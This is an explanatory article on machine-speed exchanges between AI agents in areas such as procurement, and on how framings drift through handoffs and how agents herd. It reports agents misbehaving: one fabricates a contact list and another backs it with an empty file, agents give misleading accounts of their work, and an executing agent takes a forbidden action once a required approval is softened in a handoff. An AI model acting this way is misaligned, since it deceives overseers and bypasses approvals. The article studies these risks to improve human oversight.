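# Machine-speed exchanges between AI agents and human oversight of the decisions they shape

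## What are machine-speed exchanges between AI agents, and where do people come in?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools such as a browser or an ordering system, and observes the result. Two or more agents that take one another's outputs as inputs form a multi-agent system. They can exchange messages, offers and judgments at machine speed, meaning that the exchange is over before a person could have followed it. People still take part, mostly at the end, when they receive a recommendation, a shortlist, a request for approval, or news of something the agents have already done.

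Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the harness turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and can hold an action until a person approves it. They add that verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of outputs and don't imply human-like understanding.

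Testing each agent alone is not enough to predict how a group will behave. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in a 2025 essay that even when each agent does what its owner wants, agents can produce unwanted behaviour when they interact at scale.

### How agents reach one another

Within one organisation, an agent called an orchestrator commonly splits a task, gives the pieces to sub-agents and assembles their results. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents this way to handle parts of a programming job in parallel. A handoff is the message an agent uses to pass its conclusion or work to another agent or to a person. It may be a form with fixed fields or a paragraph of free text, and it often includes a rationale, the reasons the agent attaches to its conclusion. Some companies send the whole original request with the handoff, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.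 Otherwise the receiver has to rely on the handoff alone.

Agents can also affect one another without sending anything, through a shared file, calendar or codebase. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for the list.

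Agents from different organisations need an agreed message format, or protocol, to communicate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists several. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol connect agents directly to other agents, and Google's Agent Payment Protocol lets an agent pay under a cryptographically signed mandate. When an agent sends a message to another organisation's agent, the sender normally has no access to the receiving agent's instructions or logs.

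### A purchase in under a minute

Suppose a manufacturer needs packaging by Friday. Its agent negotiates with the agents of several suppliers, and in under a minute they exchange hundreds of messages about price, quantity, delivery and penalties. A purchasing manager then gets a one-page recommendation of a supplier, with reasons and a note that the offer expires in ten minutes. If the agents sent 300 messages, reading them all before the offer expires would give her two seconds for each and no time to consider the decision.

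This illustration runs faster than most of what companies do today. The most detailed usage figures come from a seller of the technology. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) is by the chief executive of Keelvar, whose platform companies use to invite and compare suppliers' bids. Agents ran 90% of the purchasing events on that platform in the three months to July 2026, up from about 71% a year earlier, and now run more than 15,000 events a month. Most of these events involved no supplier's agent. Events with an agent on both sides rose from 74 in December 2025, the first month they took place, to 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's total. The median agent-run event takes about two hours, although Holland writes that rounds between machines can finish in minutes.

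July's count may not be typical, since it was nearly three times June's and the three-month average was only 668. Suppliers join by encoding their pricing rules once, so some of the "agents" bidding on Keelvar may be closer to a price formula than to a language model that plans and acts.

Outside that platform, few organisations connect agents to one another by design, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with human suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. So agents are common in purchasing, at least among companies that have bought the tools, but agents bargaining with other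 agents are new. Holland sees the fastest growth in freight, parcels, packaging reorders and similar goods, where requests are frequent and prices follow a formula.

Researchers have run negotiations in larger volumes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between pairs of agents built on nine models, and cites a competition with more than 180,000. The agents in the paper's own negotiations settled in about three rounds on average. At that rate, a purchase would need many suppliers or many separate terms to produce hundreds of messages.

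### Why organisations want the speed

The plainest gain is time. On Keelvar's platform, the average purchase took roughly 26 days from launch to completion in early 2023 and under two days in mid-2026. Holland also says that most of the added volume is purchases that buyers previously had no time to put out to competition. For suppliers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* lists shorter sales cycles, real-time feedback on where a bid stands, and more confidence of fair treatment, even against an entrenched rival. The same article reports that the managers who pay for the goods worry that automated negotiation will leave them with the cheapest supplier and poor quality. Talk between agents also takes little effort, so a buyer's agent can ask about options that a supplier never put on its website.

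Delay can itself cause harm. 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, reports an example from Vladimir Keil, whose company Lio sells AI purchasing agents. Keil says that when an aircraft or a data centre is being built, one part that arrives two weeks late can hold up the whole project and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cause may be one confirmation that a purchasing manager missed among 500 emails. Keil has a product to sell and names no specific case, but it is easy to believe that a project could be delayed this way, with the human as the weak point.

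Liang and Xu's experiments suggest that Keil understates the risk of letting an imperfect agent haggle over purchases below $50,000. Keil also argues that companies risk almost nothing by doing this, since otherwise nobody would haggle at all. In the experiments, the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and none for the strongest. An agent that can sign a loss-making contract is worse than no negotiation, unless something checks the figures first.

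Their results on speed are mixed as well. When they charged the agents for every extra round, delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the value the two sides could have created, though they treat that charge as a stress test, not a measure of what time really costs a firm. But some of the extra rounds led to better contracts. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and, before any charge for delay, captured more of the possible value (98.9% against 91.0%).

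Holland says the time fell from 26 days because events start without waiting in a buyer's queue, requirements are complete at the outset, talks with all suppliers happen at once, and the bids are analyzed automatically. None of these changes requires the final decision to take seconds, so a company could give its manager an hour and keep nearly all the time saved. This doesn't hold for offers that really do expire, such as a spot price for freight. But an expiry time can also be a bargaining tactic, and the manager whose page gives her ten minutes can't easily tell whether the deadline is real.

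### Four ways the exchange reaches a person

What the manager can still see and change depends on the form in which the result arrives.

With a summary or recommendation, she reads the agent's account of the bargaining. Unless the agent includes them, she doesn't see the offers it turned down, the concessions it made, or the point at which it began to weigh delivery above price, or the reverse. The account also has a framing, meaning a selection, wording and emphasis that make one reading of the facts more natural than another. She can refuse the recommendation, but she can't redo the comparison behind it without the messages. Some influences would be hard to find even in the messages, and a recommended price doesn't show them at all. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies and swapped which one sold and which one bought, the split of the gains moved by 7 to 18 percentage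 points.

A shortlist doesn't show the manager which suppliers were left out. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market, using invented data, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. Every model they tried strongly favoured the first proposal it received, and speed gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality. No people took part, and the agents chose a seller outright, so applying the result to shortlists is an inference. But if the manufacturer's agent had the same habit, the manager would see three fast suppliers, with nothing to show that speed had put them there. She could choose among them but would have no reason to ask for a fourth. If the page also had one supplier already ticked as the default, the agent's choice would go through unless she acted.

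When an agent asks a manager for approval, it shows her one complete action, such as an order for 40,000 boxes at a stated price, and waits for her answer. She can veto the order, but changing it is harder because new terms mean reopening the exchange and perhaps losing the offer. Her influence depends largely on when in the process the request comes. According to 鲍, Lio's agent at first proposes each move in a negotiation and a person confirms it before it goes out, and customers give the agent more freedom as they come to trust it. A manager who steps in at every round can still steer the terms, but this makes the exchange much slower.

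Finally, the page may report an action already taken. She can then only decide whether to try to undo the contract. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot by itself reverse a commitment to another organisation. It has to ask the other organisation, invoke the contract or take legal action, all of which happen at human speed.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees over a week in December 2025. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them. When one man collected his purchases, he could see that his agent had made a mistake, because it had bought the same snowboard he already owned. In two parallel runs, the company secretly gave about half the participants a weaker model. Across all the runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item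 when it sold and paid $2.45 less when it bought, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale), and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. The participants were volunteers from one company trading things they could do without, and they judged finished deals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a professional buyer would spot a poor contract before signing. It does suggest that people may not recognize a bad deal after it is made.

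### In the loop, on the loop, and able to change the outcome

A human is in the loop when an action waits for that person's decision, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. The narrower sense is more useful for the packaging order. If the manager receives a recommendation or an approval request, she is in the loop for the purchase, but nobody was in the loop when the agents decided what to show her. To be on the loop, she would have had to watch the exchange as it ran and be able to stop it within the minute. If she hears about the contract afterwards, she is neither in the loop nor on it.

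A person's oversight is meaningful when she has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, wherever she comes into the process.

Time covers more than the ten minutes on the page, since other requests may be waiting and any group of people can properly check only a limited number. The agent's own rationale is not enough information because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give misleading accounts of what they did. The manager needs a way to see the messages or the rejected offers without relying on the agent's summary. Competence means knowing enough about packaging and its prices to spot faults in a fluently written page, and not trusting the advice just because a machine produced it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes this knowledge, so a manager who is competent today may not be in three years. Authority is the easiest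 condition for organisations to grant on paper and withhold in practice. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause the work, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions that are not yet final. The manager also needs permission to let an attractive offer expire.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. Someone with ten minutes can make little use of the full transcript, and an extra hour does not help much if they have only the same page to read.

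## What happens to a framing as it passes from one agent to the next?

The recommendation on the purchasing manager's page may be the work of several agents. One bargains with the suppliers, another compares the bids and a third writes the page, each relying partly on what the previous one passed on. Researchers have found that a framing can, along the way, lose details, drift in some direction, or gain weight it didn't have at the start. What happens to it depends a good deal on whether the receiving agent can still see the original evidence, and on whether it is instructed to make a judgment or only to retell what it received.

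### Ten comments and a chain of three agents

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, followed a single influence through such a chain. They used 32 cases from Taiwan, where campaigners in 2025 tried to remove 31 legislators and one mayor from office by recall vote. For each case, three agents in turn judged whether the recall deserved support. All three read the same official evidence, which consisted of Wikipedia background and posts from the officials' own Facebook pages. Each agent then passed its stance, its confidence and a short rationale to the next. Hsu, Ku and Chen ran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders, and also ran three chains that each used one model throughout.

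The agents answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted it to run from -1 (strongly against the recall) to +1 (strongly for it), so one step on the original scale is a third of a point on the new one.

In the main condition, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. The researchers also ran the chains without the comments, then subtracted those answers from the answers given with them, for each case and position. An answer of +0.33 with the comments and 0 without them gives a shift of +0.33. The subtraction removes the models' own leanings, which were not neutral. Without comments, the first agents averaged -0.18. The shift can also be measured without deciding which officials deserved to be recalled.

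The pro-recall comments shifted the first agent by +0.171, about half a step, which nearly cancelled its lean against recall. The second and third agents never saw the comments but still shifted by +0.105 and +0.078. The influence therefore shrank by 54% over two handoffs, though the third agent's shift was too large to put down to chance. Anti-recall comments had a weaker effect, which also shrank along the chain (-0.066, -0.058, -0.047), although their effect on the first agent could have been chance.

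The second and third agents shifted by an average of +0.091 when only the first agent could read the comments, and by 0.032 more, or about a third, when all three could. Keeping untrusted text away from later agents therefore helped modestly. The choice of model for the first agent mattered more. Claude shifted by +0.28, GPT by +0.17 and Gemini by +0.07, though Gemini's shift was too small to be sure of. The tone of the comments mattered more than their number. Ten extreme comments moved the first agent about twice as far as ten mild ones, while fifty comments moved it less than ten did.

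### Weighing the message against the evidence

To explain the shrinking, Hsu and colleagues borrow an idea from older mathematical models of how people in a group influence one another. Each agent's answer is treated as a weighted average of two things:

new stance = *w* × stance received + (1 − *w*) × own reading of the evidence

The researchers separately measured each agent's own reading, which is the answer the same model gives when it has only the official evidence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the agent received a stance that differed from its own reading. In those cases, it moved on average 24% of the way from the received stance toward its own reading, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.76.

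Suppose three agents would each answer -0.20 from the evidence alone, a mild lean against recall, and the comments push the first one to +0.30. The second agent's answer is then 0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × (-0.20) = +0.18. The third agent receives +0.18 and answers 0.76 × 0.18 + 0.24 × (-0.20), or about +0.09. The shift caused by the comments falls from 0.50 to 0.38 to 0.29, but the third agent still favours recall because the original lean against it was small enough for the remaining shift to reverse.

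The formula describes averages, but individual handoffs varied. Receivers that disagreed with the message kept its stance unchanged 58% of the time. Corrections grew with the size of the disagreement, but less than proportionally, from 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart to 0.222 when they were three or more steps apart. The measured shift fell by 39% at the first handoff and 26% at the second, so no single value of *w* fits the whole chain.

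Receivers repeated a conflicting stance 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different one. A company that builds all its agents on one model might therefore get less correction. However, the single-model chains in this experiment also weakened the influence, and the difference between them and the mixed chains was small enough to be due to chance.

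Two features of the experiment favoured correction. Every receiver had the full official evidence, and the prompt described the previous agent's view as "for reference only" and instructed the receiver to form its own judgment. Many real handoffs have neither feature. If receivers have only the previous agent's view, *w* is 1 and the +0.30 in the example reaches the end of the chain unchanged.

The chains also had only three steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer chain would remove the influence altogether or leave some of it permanently. They covered one political topic in one language, Traditional Chinese. The models are older than today's best because the researchers wanted ones whose training data ended before the votes. Each agent heard from only one other, so the experiment didn't test herding in larger groups.

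### What the rationale carries and what an auditor can find

Hsu and colleagues then changed what went into the handoff. These runs had no matching run without the comment, so the measure is "drift", the distance between an agent's stance and its own reading of the evidence. With the full message, drift in the second and third agents averaged +0.097. It fell to +0.021 when the researchers passed on only the stance and confidence figures, and to +0.067 when they passed on only the rationale. Most of the influence therefore came from the free text. A rationale can also state a verdict in words, so the result doesn't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its tone or of a plain "I support the recall".

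Wording alone can change a model's choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of the same vote, in which people who choose option B die if too few others choose it. One description stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and the other stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. The models in the study didn't pass anything to each other, and a life-or-death puzzle is very different from a box order. But if a choice can depend this much on phrasing, it makes sense that a paragraph of reasons influences the next agent more than a bare figure does.

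In the Taiwanese experiment, an auditor who used the obvious method of searching the rationales for claims from the untrusted source would have found almost nothing. Only 14 of the exposed agents' 288 rationales (4.9%) restated a specific claim from the comments. The average shift for the other 274 was +0.147, not far below the overall figure. An auditor who read one of those would see a reasonable argument from official sources, with no claim to trace back to the comments.

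The test for a restated claim was strict, and a language model applied it rather than a person. It excluded points that an agent could have drawn from the official evidence anyway. Some of the 274 rationales may therefore have been framed by the comments in a way the test would not detect, by emphasizing a fact already in the official record.

The comments did make the tone of the rationales more negative. On a scale from -1 to +1, their sentiment fell from -0.032 in the runs without comments to -0.128 in the runs with them, and it fell in 28 of the 32 cases. The difference shows up when someone compares averages across matched runs, but it wouldn't let an auditor pick out a single suspicious rationale, and Hsu and colleagues don't offer it as a detector. An auditor could instead rerun the case without the untrusted text and compare the verdicts, or start from a record of which sources each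 agent had read.

### When the next agent has only the handoff

A framing can also change when no facts are omitted. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies conditions that ought to stop an action. In its example, someone wants to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company, but the security approval that the policy requires is missing. A reviewing agent reads the full file and correctly identifies the gap. The approval then appears in the handoff as a formality to complete later. The executing agent, which sees the handoff but not the policy, acknowledges the gap and tries to send the summary anyway.

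When the handoff passed on the blocking condition in full, the condition remained intact every time and no agent took a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of compression, the condition was weaker or missing in 97.2% of cases, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the approval for someone else to handle weakened the condition less often (76.7%) but led to a forbidden action about twice as often (60.8%).

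These rates don't estimate how often this happens in a company, because Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the requirement, used invented tasks, and had the executing agent treat the handoff as authoritative. Their repair test is more informative. When they added the full description of the condition to 64 weakened handoffs and ran them again, agents recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Prompting the agent to check for authorization was nearly as effective, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the handoffs defective, so a manager who later received one could still read that the approval was a formality.

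Sometimes the agent writing a handoff doesn't yet know what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and every agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A designer could state all of a game's rules within that limit, but for four of the six models the chain of eight ended up about where the single agent had been after four plays, and for the other two it did worse.

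Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier games, but kept the 300-character limit. On the games where they had lost the most, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. So the main problem was that each agent had been summarising a summary, not that the notes were short. Observations that only made sense together had disappeared before any agent could compare them. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points, changed little.

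False statements were rare in these notes, at 4% to 6% of the facts in the later ones, so this is mainly a study of how facts get lost. But errors that got in tended to stay. In the two strongest models' chains, the next note repeated a wrong statement in 60% and 49% of cases and corrected it in only 16% and 20%. The Taiwan agents could reread the evidence and partly undo what they had received, while the agents in Liu's ordinary chains could not go back. The two tasks are quite different, so the comparison is limited. Still, if the third purchasing agent gets a summary of a summary of the bids, it is like Liu's agents in having no way to check the original.

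Uncertainty can be lost in the same way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes handoffs in which an agent commits to one result and passes it on without the uncertainty behind it, and reports experiments in which the receiving side could no longer see that uncertainty. If two packaging suppliers were nearly tied, the next agent may learn only which one ranked higher.

### Retelling the same text many times

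Much of what agents pass along is text they have translated, shortened or rewritten for another reader, rather than a judgment. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back a hundred times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined instead. By the hundredth, a small car was getting $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it.

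This is drift and loss together, and its speed varied a lot. With one of the models, facts in news texts disappeared more than four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Most of the damage was avoidable. When the researchers reduced the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, accuracy on the French route dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Tighter instructions also helped. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and few business processes involve translating anything a hundred times. The experiment therefore shows that drift and loss can build up, but not how much to expect in a chain of three.

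Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at the direction of the drift. Six models, also older, retold 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers found that properties such as toxicity and length moved toward resting points, which they call attractors. They estimate these with a straight line:

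final value = *s* × initial value + (1 − *s*) × resting point

Here *s* is the share of a text's original distance from the resting point that remains after the chain, and 1 − *s* is the strength of the pull. This has the same form as the weighting of handoffs above, but while the pull in the Taiwanese chains was toward the agent's reading of the case, here it is toward a value that depends on the model and the task, whatever the text is about. Hsu and colleagues admit that they can't rule out some pull toward such a value in their results, since they didn't test whether agents were returning to the evidence or to the model's usual answer.

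Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell almost to zero within a few steps. The spread of positivity stayed largely the same when the agents only rephrased, and changed more when they had more freedom. So if each agent only rephrased it, an angry complaint about a supplier would probably end up polite but still negative.

Toxicity after one retelling did not reliably predict toxicity after many. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step, but much more toxic after nine. A company that tested only one handoff for toxicity would have picked the worse model for a nine-step chain.

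### The summary that a person reads

The last handoff usually goes to a person, often as a summary. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. They used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, negative texts became neutral somewhat more often than neutral texts became negative. The models were small or old, and some of the changes may be labelling errors.

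A later version of this work also tested readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* gives the figures as 84% and 52%, a gap of 32 percentage points. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* adds that there were 70 participants and that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that became positive. In the 2025 version, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries flipped from negative to positive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong change of framing can sway a buyer, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an ordinary summary.

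A much larger audit of newer tools is more reassuring. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of the negative articles, and more negative for only 8.8% of the neutral ones. Anger faded in the summaries of more than half of the articles that expressed it. The summaries also reduced political slant far more often than they added it.

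The summaries softened articles unevenly, though, toning down 41.2% of those favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think the difference may come from how the articles express their views rather than from a bias in the tools. A calmer summary helps a purchasing manager if the suppliers' agents used heated sales language, but less so if the original contained a warning that ought to have alarmed her. In Sun and colleagues' example, weakening the approval requirement also made the text calmer.

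Summaries can also amplify a framing. Zhai and Ching (2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon shows above its customer reviews and found that fake reviews influence them disproportionately. They argue that the summaries pick out themes common to many reviews, and fake reviews are worded alike, so whatever the fake reviews praise looks like a common theme. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, another version of the same work, reports that sellers who manipulated reviews also gained more in sales rank than their competitors after the summaries appeared. Zhai and Ching had to infer which products had fake reviews from indirect signs, such as credibility grades from an outside service, but they got the same result with several of these signs. The same could happen when an agent summarizes feedback on suppliers, if one supplier has arranged for twenty similar testimonials. Another agent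 or a manager who receives only the summary can't see that the testimonials sound alike.

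## How can a group of agents settle on an answer before anyone looks?

Unlike an agent in a chain, which hears from one predecessor, an agent in a group may see what dozens of others have chosen, and copying them can look sensible. An information cascade is a run of choices in which later choosers copy earlier ones and set aside their own evidence. It can start after only two choices, so a group of agents may settle on an answer long before a person looks at the exchange.

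### Two early choices are enough

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that perfectly rational people can all end up copying a mistake. Their model applies easily to purchasing. Suppose agents decide one after another whether to accept a new supplier, who is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has one piece of private evidence, such as a past customer's delivery record, that points to the right decision 70% of the time. Each can see what the earlier agents decided, but not their evidence.

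The first agent follows its own evidence. The second agent makes the same choice if its own evidence supports it. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second agent chooses at random. If both accept, the third agent can infer that the first one's evidence was favourable and that the second one's probably was too. Together these outweigh one unfavourable piece of evidence, so the third agent accepts even if its own evidence is unfavourable. Later agents therefore learn nothing new from its choice. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third and also accepts, as does every agent after it. Two initial rejections start a run of rejections in the same way. If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the third relies on its own evidence, as the first did.

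If the supplier is in fact good, the first agent accepts with probability 0.7. The second then accepts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for favourable evidence plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin. The first two decisions therefore come out like this:

both accept: 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595

both reject: 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195

they disagree: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

After a disagreement, the next two agents face the same odds again, so in the long run only the first two outcomes count. The group settles on the right answer in 0.595 / 0.79, or about 75%, of cases and on the wrong one in about 25%. It settles within two decisions in 79% of cases and within four in 96%.

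An agent that ignored the others would be right 70% of the time, so watching them adds only about five percentage points, however long the line is. Together, the agents hold enough evidence for a far better answer. The majority of 25 pooled delivery records would be right about 98% of the time, and the majority of 101 would almost never be wrong.

A manager who checked afterwards might find a hundred acceptances in a row. In this model she should be only 75% sure that the supplier is good, because the last 98 add no evidence.

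The order of the evidence alone can decide the outcome. In an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), everyone accepts after two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones, but everyone rejects if the same four signals come in the opposite order. The paper also shows that a slightly better-informed first chooser can make the group less accurate. The second agent then defers to the first instead of tossing a coin, so the whole line relies on one agent's evidence and is right only a little more than 70% of the time. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by having the most senior vote last. A company risks the same problem if it lets its strongest model answer first, in view of the others.

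A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. If someone publishes one more unfavourable record after the two acceptances, the shared confidence in the supplier falls from 75% to 57%, and the next agent's own evidence matters again. A person can therefore get the agents to judge for themselves again by adding a single relevant fact at the right time, provided she knows they have stopped.

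The trap depends on agents seeing one another's choices without the evidence behind them. If they could see all the earlier records, a long enough run of contrary ones would eventually change the group's answer. Passing on a paragraph of argument is no substitute for sharing the records, since in the Taiwanese recall experiment the rationale had most of the influence on later agents. Agents also reveal more by reporting a number than by choosing between two options, because an estimate on a fine scale usually reflects some of an agent's own evidence, even when it relies heavily on the others.

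### 168,480 agents and 48 songs

Unlike the agents in this model, real language models don't reason perfectly and might copy one another more or less than they should. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In the original experiment, people downloaded unfamiliar songs, and only some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song.

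The new experiment used 48 songs that an AI system had just written, so that none could have been in any model's training data. Each agent got a persona with an age, a country and favourite types of music. It read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing any music, and answered yes or no to recommending each one.

For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 "worlds". In one, the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In each of eight others, 720 agents took turns and could see how many recommendations every song had received so far in that world, with the titles in random order. In each of the remaining eight, 720 agents took turns and could see the same counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first. The total was 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

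The researchers took each song's share of the recommendations in a world and calculated two main measures from the shares. The first is divergence from independent judgment:

divergence = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share in a world with visible counts and *q* is its share in the independent world. The result is zero if the shares are identical and grows as the difference between them grows. The other measure is unpredictability, the average gap between a song's shares in two parallel worlds that started the same.

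A market with two songs shows why both measures are useful. Suppose independent agents split 50–50, but in each of two worlds where agents can see the counts, they split 80–20. If the same song wins in both worlds, each has a divergence of about 0.19 and unpredictability is zero. The counts pushed agents away from their independent judgment, but in the same direction both times. If a different song wins in each world, divergence is still about 0.19 but unpredictability is 0.6, and the winner depended on chance early on.

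Divergence and unpredictability both rose in all 13 models when agents could see the counts. On average, divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts alone and four times with the ranked list. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other eight, which answered directly, diverged two to three times as far and were nearly twice as unpredictable. With the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, and three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

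The first few agents had a lot of influence. Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' final popularity among later agents with their popularity among the first 30 of the 720 agents. They also compared each world's overall result with the independent one. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Group | Condition | Match with independent choices | Match with the first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
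| People | Counts only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Counts and ranking | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Counts only | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | Counts and ranking | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Direct-answer models | Counts only | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Direct-answer models | Counts and ranking | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Shared taste must explain part of the match between the first 30 agents' choices and the later ranking, but taste alone wouldn't make those 30 predict the ranking better than the 1,440 agents that chose independently. The most extreme case was the small model Gemma 3 4B, where the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ranking almost perfectly (0.998) and the independent choices hardly predicted it (0.118).

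### Cascades that don't correct themselves

People in Music Lab copied one another too, but good songs tended to recover. Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations to see whether the later half was closer to independent taste. It was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds with people, but in the worlds with models it was sometimes closer and sometimes further away, and with the ranked list the average change was close to zero. The model worlds ended after 720 agents, so a longer run might still have corrected itself. But a later correction would not help with a purchase that finishes in under a minute, because the order would already have been placed.

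The comparison with people is loose because Music Lab's participants listened to real bands, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, sampled as many as they liked, and in the counts-only version saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and write that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the models didn't. Some of the apparent human copying in the ranked worlds may therefore come from people reading from the top, in which case the models' extra tendency to herd is larger than the figures suggest.

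More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was -0.85 with the ranked list, where -1 would mean that every more capable model diverged less than every weaker one. With counts alone it was -0.55, just short of statistical significance. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so today's leading models may herd less still. But the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either. The researchers also note that their agents couldn't argue, had no reason to please anyone, and faced an easy task, and that influence may be stronger where these conditions differ.

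When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, divergence in the ranked worlds fell somewhat in every model, from 1.19 to 0.75 on average. Reducing the randomness of the direct-answer models' output did not lower divergence.

The experiment shows that agents abandon their independent judgment, but it can't show whether this leads them to wrong answers, because songs have no correct ranking. Agents comparing suppliers can be wrong, and if each one sees a running tally of which bid the others prefer, that tally may reflect little beyond the first few opinions.

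### Taking the first offer

A market can also settle early because agents favor whatever arrives first, even if no agent copies another. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, a customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers tested search order and proposal order separately. When three identical businesses swapped places in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived had a far stronger effect. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

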